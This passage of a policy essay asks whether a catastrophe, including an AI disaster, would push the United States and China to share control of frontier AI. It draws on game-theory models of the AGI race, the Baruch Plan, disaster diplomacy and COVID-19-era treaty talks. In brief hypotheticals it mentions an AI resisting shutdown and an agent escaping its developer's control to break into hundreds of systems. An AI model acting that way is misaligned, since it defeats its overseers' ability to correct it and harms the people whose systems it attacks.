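No state is clearly able to do this for the United States and China, which are themselves the rivals. If a catastrophe badly damaged one and spared the other, the survivor could offer aid in return for control of the other's AI industry. The result would resemble the Ruhr Authority, which the victors imposed, more than the European Coal and Steel Community that replaced it. If the survivor could override every decision, the two would not be sharing control. Countries that supply chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan, might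 have some influence, because both rivals would need their machines to rebuild computing capacity. They could refuse to sell to states that rejected joint control. But they could not force either rival to accept inspections of the chips it still had, and they might depend too heavily on American protection or Chinese trade to try.

### Could a catastrophe make control easier?

A catastrophe might also remove obstacles to control. Frightened legislatures grant emergency powers, which let governments act quickly. About two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States stopped civilian car production, one of its largest industries, and the ban lasted until 1945. A government with similar powers over AI training might be able to stop it without years of legislation.

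Opponents of shared control might lose influence too. Alfried Krupp, whose family firm was among the most powerful in the Ruhr, was in prison for war crimes during most of the talks on the coal and steel treaty. AI companies that the public blamed for millions of deaths might have few defenders in Washington or Beijing.

A severe catastrophe might also leave less to control, because a long power failure or a war could destroy data centres and the factories that make their chips. If only 20 large data centres survived, inspectors could watch them all.

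This argument is right about legal authority, but governments can use the power to stop an industry to take it over instead. After the United States halted civilian car production, the factories made tanks and aircraft engines. A government could similarly put its remaining chips into a national AI programme. The loss of chips might also give states less time to agree than it seems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given AI falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for the loss of 90 per cent of computing power in about two years. Progress would probably be slower after such a loss, because researchers need computers to test their ideas, but states would still have to agree quickly to benefit from the delay.

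### The functions most likely to fail

A recognised authority is the most robust of the six functions. It needs few people, the law provides for replacing them, and England kept one through the Black Death. Germany had lost its government in 1945, but to conquest, which is a less likely result of a pandemic or a blackout.

Technical staff and the means of inspection look much weaker. They depend on specialists, travel and up-to-date records, and European officials found their technical knowledge inadequate even in an imaginary crisis, with no physical damage. After an AI had spread, secure communications would probably fail first, and without them neither side could tell whether the other was keeping an agreement, or even whether it had made one.

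The weakest functions most limit the chance that all six survive in both countries. Suppose that in each country four functions each have a 95 per cent chance of surviving, the other two each have a 50 per cent chance, and all the chances are independent. All six would then survive in both countries about 4 per cent of the time. Making the four strong functions certain to survive would raise this only to about 6 per cent, while improving the two weak ones to 80 per cent each would raise it to about 27 per cent. Real failures would tend to occur together, which would improve the odds somewhat.

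The two countries could share some of what they need, however. A team of inspectors from less damaged states could serve both, and a single trusted line would connect both capitals. A shared body is easier to staff than two national ones, but the rivals would have to trust it when each might suspect the other of causing the disaster.

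## Whether rival states would unite or race harder

If a disaster left Washington and Beijing able to negotiate, each would still have to choose between slowing AI development together and trying to build more advanced AI first. Fear could lead to either choice, because a government that has seen the damage AI can do might want nobody to build more of it, or might want to make sure that nobody else builds it first.

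### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher, models this choice in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. With slightly simplified symbols, the model uses five quantities:

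- V, the value of an AGI that works as intended
- p, the chance that it does
- s, the share of V that goes to the follower
- D, the cost to each state if the AGI goes catastrophically wrong
- I, what the leader spends to deploy it

The leader can expect a payoff of

(1 − s)pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and the follower can expect

spV − (1 − p)D.

Both lose (1 − p)D on average, because the follower suffers from the leader's catastrophe as much as the leader does. A state choosing between leading and following compares the two payoffs, and the catastrophe drops out of the comparison. As long as s is below one half, leading is better whenever V is greater than

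I / ((1 − 2s)p).

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. D does not appear in the result, so the severity of a catastrophe does not affect the decision, whether it costs a trillion dollars or ends civilisation.

A leader still loses on average unless V is also greater than

(I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − s)p).

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy an AGI even though they expect to be worse off. Suppose I is 1, p is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. Both states race once V passes 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile only above 3.75 if D is 10, and only above 26.25 if D is 100. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states race against their own interests. One of the paper's propositions subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is correct. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result for companies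 that divide their resources between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, they race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make striking less attractive. A state that holds back in the AI race has no such protection, because its rival's AI can still cause a catastrophe.

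Distrust makes matters worse. Suppose each state believes that its own AGI would work as intended with probability p₁, and its rival's with a lower probability, p₂. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading is

p₁V − I + D(p₁ − p₂).

D affects the decision again, but here a larger D gives a state more reason to race. If p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.7 and I is 1, a state will race for an AGI worth more than 1.25 when D is zero, and for one worth more than 0.625 when D is 5. When D reaches 10, it would deploy even an AGI worth nothing to stop its rival from going first.

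A warning shot could therefore speed up the race. If it convinces both governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, and each still trusts its own engineers more than the other's, both have a stronger reason to hurry. Each can easily believe that its own AI is safer, though they cannot both be right. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified building AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

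### Where the model's assumptions fail

The cancellation effect depends on comparing leading with following, which leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. A state that trusted its rival to wait would compare deploying an AGI with a world that has none, so D would count in full. Tan acknowledges this, saying the model describes a race already under way. The model therefore explains why states in a race do not slow down, but it does little to show whether they could agree to end it.

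The model also assumes that a catastrophe harms both states equally, which Tan lists among its simplifications. If the losses differ, the shared part cancels out and only the difference affects the decision. With the numbers used above, a leader that expected to lose 20 more than the follower would need an AGI worth 6.25 before racing, instead of 1.25. An accident that mainly damaged the country where it happened could therefore deter a leader from racing, while one that did most of its damage abroad could encourage it.

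Tan treats a warning shot as information about D, but it could also change p. People who had watched an AI resist being shut down would probably conclude that the next one was less likely to work as intended. In Tan's equation, halving p from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the value AGI must have before states start to race, from 1.25 to 2.5 times the cost of deploying it. This helps only a little if AGI is very valuable. If it were worth 100 times the cost of deploying it, p would have to fall to 1 per cent before a state stopped racing.

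The follower's share may be the most important assumption. Tan sets it near zero, reasoning that the first state to have AGI would dominate the other completely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest that the United States should make itself resilient, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A resilient country has less reason to rush because it expects to survive coming second.

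If the two states split the benefits equally, s is one half and no prize is large enough to make leading worthwhile. Tan calculates the share that would make competing states wait as long as a planner who counted both countries' losses. That share is 40 per cent when D is 10 and 49 per cent when D is 100, with the other numbers unchanged. Joint control of frontier AI could divide the benefits this way, so it would remove the incentive to race if states could establish it.

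Tan expects inspection to calm the race at first, because a state that knows its rival is years from finishing can take its time. But if inspectors later report that the rival has nearly finished, the state that is behind may deploy whatever it has. Inspectors could make the last stage of a race more dangerous unless the states had already agreed to share its results.

### A game in which both states can hold back

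A simple game with invented numbers shows what changes when rival states can hold back. Winning the race is worth 10, and an even race is worth 5 to each state. If both hold back, each gets 4, but a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. If either state races, there is a 0.2 chance of a disaster in which each loses D.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | A: 4; B: 4 | A: −0.2D; B: 10 − 0.2D |
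| State A races | A: 10 − 0.2D; B: −0.2D | A: 5 − 0.2D; B: 5 − 0.2D |

When D is below 5, both states prefer racing each other to holding back together. Between 5 and 30, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both held back, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. Mutual restraint becomes stable when D exceeds 30, because 10 − 0.2D is then less than 4, so a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

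But mutual racing is also stable. If the rival races anyway, the risk of disaster already exists, so joining in gains 5 and adds no risk. This is the cancellation effect again, and it holds however large D is.

Each state's choice now depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. The larger D is, the less confidence it needs to hold back itself. The last column of the next table assumes that the chance of a disaster rises to 0.3 if both states race.

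| D | Confidence needed if the risk stays at 0.2 | Confidence needed if two racers raise it to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 40 | 71% | 33% |
| 50 | 56% | Anything above zero |
| 100 | 26% | None |
| 200 | 13% | None |

In the last column, joining a race adds to the danger, so once D exceeds 50, a state does better by holding back even if its rival races. If each state's project had an independent 0.2 chance of causing the disaster, the risk with two racers would be 0.36, and holding back against a racing rival would be better once D passed about 31. Rivals would therefore need to trust each other much less if they believed that the danger came from every project that gets close to AGI, rather than only from the first AGI.

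D is the harm that governments think a future catastrophe would do. A disaster that has already happened cannot be undone, so it affects their choice only through what they learn from it about the next one, and they may learn different things. Mutual restraint is stable only if each state thinks that the chance of a disaster multiplied by D is more than 6. Suppose D is 60. A government that puts the chance at 0.2 gets 12 and is willing to hold back. If its rival puts the chance at 0.05, the rival gets 3 and races, so the first government has to race too.

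Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find the same pattern with other assumptions in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that accelerating makes a state more likely to come first but imposes a shared cost on both. If coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and accelerating against a cautious rival raises a state's chance of coming first from 50 to 90 per cent, the state gains 4 on average, before the shared cost. Restraint can hold if that cost is more than 4, but in every game they model, a state accelerates if it expects its rival to. They conclude that states need ways to verify what the other is doing.

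In a repeated version of the game, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI looks distant, provided that steady development benefits states more than racing in the meantime. States then have more to lose from a rival's retaliation in later rounds. The arrival of AGI ends the game, so no later round remains in which to punish cheating. A warning shot late in the race would therefore come when promises were least credible.

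*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, argues that a treaty can be stable once the chance of doom exceeds a certain threshold. That threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post leaves aside domestic politics and the personalities of leaders. In the first games of RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, each side does best by sabotaging the other, and only adding existential risks that build up over time creates conditions for cooperation.

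### What disasters have done to rivalries

Ilan Kelman has spent more than two decades studying whether disasters bring enemies together. His *Acting on disaster diplomacy* describes Greece and Turkey as one of the first cases. The two countries sent each other rescuers after earthquakes in August and September 1999, and that December Greece stopped blocking Turkey's candidacy for the European Union. But their foreign ministers had begun talks before the first earthquake, after the war in Kosovo gave them a shared problem.

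The other cases mostly follow the same pattern. Disaster Diplomacy, the website of Kelman's research project, concludes that disasters can speed up diplomacy for some weeks or months if it already had another basis, such as trade or secret negotiations. Over the following years, distrust and changes of leadership matter more, and disasters sometimes make conflicts worse. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 hit Aceh, in Indonesia, and Sri Lanka, both of which had separatist conflicts. Aceh had a peace agreement within eight months, while Sri Lanka returned to full-scale war. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh* concludes that disasters often help diplomatic progress along but rarely create it.

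By this account, an AI disaster would help most if American and Chinese officials were already negotiating about shared control, and the incident channel they promised in 2026 is a modest start. But cooperating after an AI disaster would be harder than after an earthquake, because people would have caused the disaster and better AI could help a state win a war.

Psychologists have also tested whether shared problems reduce hostility. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and set them against each other in contests. The boys soon raided each other's cabins. Eating together did not help, but hostility faded after the experimenters arranged a series of problems that neither group could solve alone, including a failed water supply and a stalled truck. A single joint task had only a brief effect. If governments responded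 the same way, several shared scares would reduce hostility more than one large one. But the adults who ran the camp had authority over both groups, and no one has such authority over Washington and Beijing.

After a disaster, people may also look for someone to blame. During the Black Death, many European towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and killed or expelled them. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) finds that the plague made persecution more likely overall, but that towns where more people died were less likely to persecute Jews, perhaps because survivors depended more on one another. Persecution was also less common where Jews were important to the local economy. This gives some reason to hope that worse disasters do not always lead to more blame. The finding is weaker evidence about rival states, because a government may want to depend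 less on its rival after a disaster.

Rivals have kept their most important weapon from each other even when facing a severe common threat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together from 1941. In 1943 the American and British leaders agreed that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, a limited form of joint control. But they kept the project secret from Stalin, who learned of it from spies.

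### Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It did no harm, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Americans already knew about Soviet nuclear weapons and missile tests, but Sputnik made them feel the danger. Within a year Congress had created NASA and approved a large education spending programme, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

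In January 1958, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union use space only for peaceful purposes. Moscow would agree only if the United States closed its bases abroad, and the race continued. In 1963, President Kennedy suggested a joint expedition to the moon. Congress responded by barring NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any communist country without congressional approval.

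Sputnik is an imperfect comparison because it was a rival's success, while a serious AI incident can be both a success and a failure. An agent that breaks into hundreds of well-defended systems has escaped its developer's control, but it has also shown what that developer's technology can do. Military planners in another country could well pay more attention to the capability than to the loss of control.

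The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a better result. Both governments knew they had come close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The danger came from their confrontation, so neither could remove it by getting ahead. But under both agreements, each side kept control of its own weapons. The Soviet Union went from fewer than 100 intercontinental missiles at the time of the crisis to more than 1,000 by 1970.

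### What players do in AI crisis exercises

Exercises about AI crises suggest that people's response depends on how much they think AI would benefit whoever develops it first. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe RAND exercises in which participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. People who agreed about the facts of the scenario could therefore disagree about whether they were in a race.

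*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. In the games, races were destabilising, and international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The designers built many of these dynamics into the game, so the sessions are better evidence of how players reason under pressure than of what would happen in a real race. Players also face no real consequences for being trusting or reckless, and Chinese leaders might behave differently from the people who play them.

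### The attempt to share control of atomic energy

The closest historical test of pooling came in 1946. The Second World War had killed more than 60 million people, and the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 by the end of 1945. In November 1945, the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate military defence against such weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. In January 1946, the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls, and the US State Department asked five consultants for a plan. The consultants were chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, and reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape the plan.

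Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) explains why they gave up on it as the main safeguard. Making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so a country's promise to do only the first would depend on good faith. One type of uranium plant alone would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the plant as well as its operators did, question people of every rank and keep track of scientists. Few able people would want the job, and the inspectors' presence would cause constant friction. Above all, each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

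The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than national governments, should own or control the world's uranium and run the plants that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Inspection would become much simpler, because the discovery of a national government running a dangerous plant would be a warning in itself, and inspectors would not need to work out the government's intentions.

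The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If one state seized those on its territory, everyone would know, and the others could respond using plants of their own. The consultants made this possible by identifying a material that every bomb project needed, much as training frontier AI requires advanced chips.

Their plan left the larger American concessions until later. The United States would hand over its secrets and plants in stages, starting with control of raw materials, and the plan set no deadline for it to stop making bombs. If the arrangement collapsed during the transition, the plants would still be on American soil. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year bomb programme.

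President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, according to the text of his 14 June 1946 speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). No state could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the whole system of control was working. The plan would have truly pooled control, since neither Washington nor Moscow could have overruled the authority.

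Delegates listened with approval, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause unrealistic. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls, with the veto left in place. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

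The commission approved the main American proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspection of declared plants but still rejected international ownership. The commission reported an impasse in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The main difficulty was the order of steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveys and given up its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Each side asked the other to hold back first, and in the game above, a state that holds back while its rival races gets nothing.

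Baruch's stand on the veto made agreement less likely, but probably did not decide the matter. Acheson later wrote that Moscow could only have understood the talk of punishment as an American threat of war with UN approval. Dropping that talk would have removed a grievance, but the United States would still have been the only country with the bomb. Stalin also had reason to expect the Western countries to outvote him in any international authority, and foreign inspectors would have seen much of what the Soviet Union kept secret, which included even ordinary maps.

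It is doubtful that Stalin wanted an agreement. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. The Americans also had doubts. Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm themselves. In August 1946 Truman signed a law that stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

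This failure is a serious problem for the view that a large enough disaster would bring about pooling. Few imaginable AI disasters would be worse than the Second World War, and advocates had a detailed plan ready seven months after Hiroshima. The United States proposed pooling, as the severity argument implies it would, but the rivals did not agree on it. West Germany and France did pool their coal and steel a few years later, when West Germany was under occupation and both countries depended on American help. The United States and the Soviet Union had both won the war, and no other country could press them to compromise.

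The Hiroshima bomb did what its makers wanted and helped to end the war. Stalin learned from it that atomic weapons were terrible and that he needed one. An AI that escaped from everyone's control would make owning such a system look less attractive, so the Baruch Plan is better evidence of how states would respond to a deliberate AI attack than to a loss of control.

### Four kinds of disaster

A disaster of a given size could have quite different effects on the race depending on who caused it.

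After an accident with its own AI, a government has reason to trust its engineers less, which in Tan's model weakens the case for going first. The direct damage would also fall largely in its own country. But the government may hide what happened, or worry that its rival will overtake it during a pause. The Soviet Union had already stopped nuclear testing when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. Eighteen days later, Mikhail Gorbachev extended the halt and offered to meet President Reagan to agree on a ban. The United States refused and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

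A rival's accident is more likely to encourage racing. It makes a government think its rival's AI is less safe, but may not change its view of its own. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies stressed that their reactors had a safer design, which was true and served their interests. RAND suggests that skill in managing AI incidents could become a source of national advantage, so a government might publicize its rival's failure in order to win customers and allies. If the damage crosses the border, the affected country has a grievance, as Sweden did in 1986, and can demand notification and better safeguards. Pooling would be most likely if American and Chinese systems failed in the same way at about the same time, since neither government could then believe that its own AI was the safe one.

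If one rival deliberately attacks the other with AI, joint control is hardly conceivable until the conflict is over. The two may well cooperate against an attack by someone else. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Russia shared intelligence with the United States and accepted American bases in Central Asia. Yet that December, President Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty that limited both countries' missile defences. Having a common enemy had not changed what the two countries feared from each other.

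The last possibility is that nobody knows the cause. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, killing about 260 people. A naval inquiry blamed a mine without saying who had laid it. Many Americans blamed Spain, and within ten weeks the two countries were at war, though they had other quarrels over Cuba. In 1976 an investigation led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in the ship's coal store had probably caused the explosion.

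The cause of an AI disaster could easily be unclear, since a state could attack through systems that appeared to be acting alone, and an AI acting alone could leave evidence that pointed to a state. The officials in RAND's Los Angeles exercise wanted to confront China if it was responsible and to ask for its help if an AI had acted alone. While they waited for proof, they would have had to prepare for both, and Beijing would have seen the preparations. Suspicion can also outlast the emergency, as it has in the dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

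## What COVID-19 shows about shared control after a global disaster

COVID-19 was the deadliest sudden disaster to hit every major power since the Second World War. Their governments kept functioning and had years to respond, so the pandemic is the best recent evidence of what rival states will share after a common danger has killed millions of people.

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than expected from normal death rates, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Governments had reported only about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation first estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for the same two years, with a range that did not overlap with WHO's, and later lowered its estimate to 15.9 million. The Economist's model, which also covers later years, gave a total of roughly 18 to 35 million.

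In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the world to lose $13.8 trillion of output by the end of 2024, compared with its pre-pandemic forecast. Stuart Russell's figure of $16 trillion is similar, but it also matches an estimate that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers made in 2020 for the United States alone. About half of their estimate was the value of lost lives and health. A worldwide total that counted lives the same way would be much larger.

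### What states shared and what they kept

Scientists shared data quickly, sometimes without their government's approval. On 11 January 2020 Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, put the virus's genome online on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification". Moderna finalized the design of its vaccine within two days of seeing the genome. Researchers eventually uploaded more than 15 million genomes to GISAID, the largest shared database.

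Sharing information could harm the country that shared it. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant within days of finding it, and Britain, the European Union and the United States almost immediately restricted travel from the region. Any government that saw this had a reason to delay its next report. An AI incident channel would have the same problem if the first country to report a dangerous failure lost customers or came under sanctions.

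Governments were much less willing to share goods. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or restricted exports of medical supplies. Germany stopped exports of masks and other protective equipment even to its EU partners. It lifted the ban about two weeks later, once the EU had restricted exports to the rest of the world.

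The European Commission went on to buy vaccines for all 27 EU members, and in July 2020 their governments agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together, although Germany had long resisted joint borrowing. This is evidence that a disaster can lead states to share decisions they had kept to themselves. But these states were allies and already had a common court, market and budget.

COVAX was the main attempt to share vaccines worldwide. WHO, Gavi and CEPI set it up in 2020 to buy doses for many countries at once and distribute them by population. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for 20 per cent of the people in each participating country. China joined in October 2020. The United States stayed out until Joe Biden became president in January 2021.

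Governments that joined COVAX could still buy vaccines directly, and rich countries had reserved most of the early supply before COVAX could pay for it. COVAX then relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as a huge wave of infections began, India halted most vaccine exports and did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in January 2022, by which time it should have shipped 2 billion. It had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

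Despite its shortcomings, COVAX prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries, according to Gavi. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines would have prevented about 45 per cent more deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of its population.

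An elected government would be very unlikely to export vaccines while thousands of its own people were dying each day. COVAX had no safeguard like the one in the 1946 atomic plan, which would have spread nuclear plants among countries in case one state seized those on its territory. Joint control of frontier AI would need a similar safeguard, because most advanced chips would remain in a few countries whose governments could take them back in an emergency.

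### What the new rules require

Before COVID-19, WHO members already had to report dangerous outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which they had rewritten in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. They amended the regulations in June 2024. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alarm. Each state must name an authority to carry out the regulations, and a committee of member states supports that work. The amendments apply to every state that does not reject them in time, so they took effect for most members in September 2025. The United States rejected them. The amendments improve outbreak reporting but do not let WHO investigate an outbreak on a state's territory without that state's consent.

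Members had also agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a new pandemic treaty, which they hoped to finish by May 2024, but they needed another year. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes how negotiators worked for over 24 hours on what they hoped would be the final day and still disagreed about technology transfer, which would help factories in other countries make vaccines and drugs. Some governments wanted it to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted a way to compel access to manufacturing know-how during a crisis.

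WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Another 59 countries, including the United States, were absent. The text published by WHO (2025) contains many duties, but their wording usually leaves the decision to each government.

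| Subject | What the agreement says | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety (Article 4) | Each state's prevention plan must cover the management of biological risks in laboratories | National law and available resources |
| Technology transfer (Article 11) | Each state promotes or encourages it | Only "as mutually agreed" |
| Vaccines, drugs and tests (Article 12) | In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of production, at least 10 per cent as a donation | An annex must settle how this works |
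| Government purchases (Article 14) | Each state considers setting some aside for countries in difficulty | It only has to consider it |
| Emergency trade measures (Article 14) | States recognise that these should be proportionate and temporary | No ban on export restrictions |
| National stockpiles (Article 14) | States should avoid holding much more than they need | "Should" rather than "shall" |

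Article 12 comes closest to shared control. WHO would sign legally binding contracts with manufacturers and distribute part of the world's supply according to need. But the contracts would bind companies rather than governments, and Article 14 would not stop a government from holding doses at its border, as India did.

The agreement also explicitly protects national authority. Under the clause summarised in IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, WHO gets no power to dictate national laws or policies or to require a state to take specific actions. States will report on their progress to a conference of all the parties, but on prevention the conference can adopt only "guidelines, recommendations and other non-binding measures". The agreement gives no one the authority to punish a state that ignores it.

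The pandemic agreement's definitions cover organisations such as the EU, whose members have given them the power to make binding decisions. Governments therefore described pooled authority in the text but chose not to create any for pandemics. Critics on the left call the agreement toothless, and some on the right fear it will override national governments. The text supports the first complaint much more than the second.

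### An agreement that no state can sign yet

Under the resolution that adopted the agreement, also published by WHO (2025), countries can sign the agreement only after WHO members adopt the annex to Article 12. The annex would have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for writing the annex and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

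The dispute is about who must give something first. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains that developed countries want anonymous access to the genetic sequences. But nobody can hold an unknown user to a promise of vaccines. Developing countries therefore fear, reasonably after COVAX, that they will hand over their data and get nothing back. Developed countries could reply that registration and contracts might slow the research that vaccines depend on.

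In September 2026 one of the accord's architects warned that delay could put the process at risk (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). But Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found that some delegations that month saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. His account comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours developing countries. More than six years after the outbreak, some governments evidently still cared more about getting the annex right than about finishing it soon.

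The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Governments reported significant progress and planned three more rounds between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Even an Ebola epidemic in Congo had not led to a quick agreement. When the round opened, WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, urged members to finish the annex. No country could ratify the agreement until they did, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

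Sixty countries must then ratify it before it takes effect, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. WHO's 2003 tobacco convention needed 40 ratifications and took effect 21 months after its adoption. If members adopt the annex in May 2027 and the pandemic agreement moves at the same speed, it will take effect in early 2029, nine years after the pandemic began. States therefore need much longer to put such an agreement into practice than the 41 months they spent negotiating the main text. The resolution urges states to follow the agreement "on a voluntary basis" if another pandemic starts before it takes effect.

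The United States is unlikely to be one of the 60. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the country to leave WHO and stop negotiating the agreement. The order cited WHO's handling of COVID-19 and what it called a failure to stay independent of political influence. By the American account, the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article from the right-wing Canadian outlet Rebel News.

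The US withdrawal deprived WHO of a major source of money and of a member that is home to several of the largest vaccine makers. Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, notes that China is set to become WHO's largest contributor. That could make the organisation look even less neutral to Washington and make an American return harder. The pandemic led most states to negotiate a treaty, but it also gave the most powerful state a reason to leave the body that would administer it.

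### The dispute over the origin

Nobody has established whether the virus first infected people through wild animals or through an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan. WHO's advisory group on the virus's origins reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or enough information about the laboratories' work and safety. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. Chernobyl's fallout, by contrast, could be traced to one reactor within days.

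The United States and China began blaming each other before anyone could have known how the pandemic began. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. The same month, the G7 foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because the United States insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took more than three months to support a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic, largely because Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether to mention WHO. That September the White House said it would not join COVAX because it would not let organisations influenced by WHO and China constrain it.

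Countries that asked for an investigation also took a risk. Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, and a month later China imposed tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said it was responding to unfair pricing, but few outside observers believed this was the whole reason. International experts reached Wuhan only in January 2021, for a joint study with Chinese scientists, and depended on their hosts for data. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase that would have included laboratory audits.

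This failure came at the inspection step, when inspectors were asking about past events rather than looking for a secret weapon. A government that fears blame has a strong reason to keep investigators out, and refusing them makes it look guilty whether or not it is.

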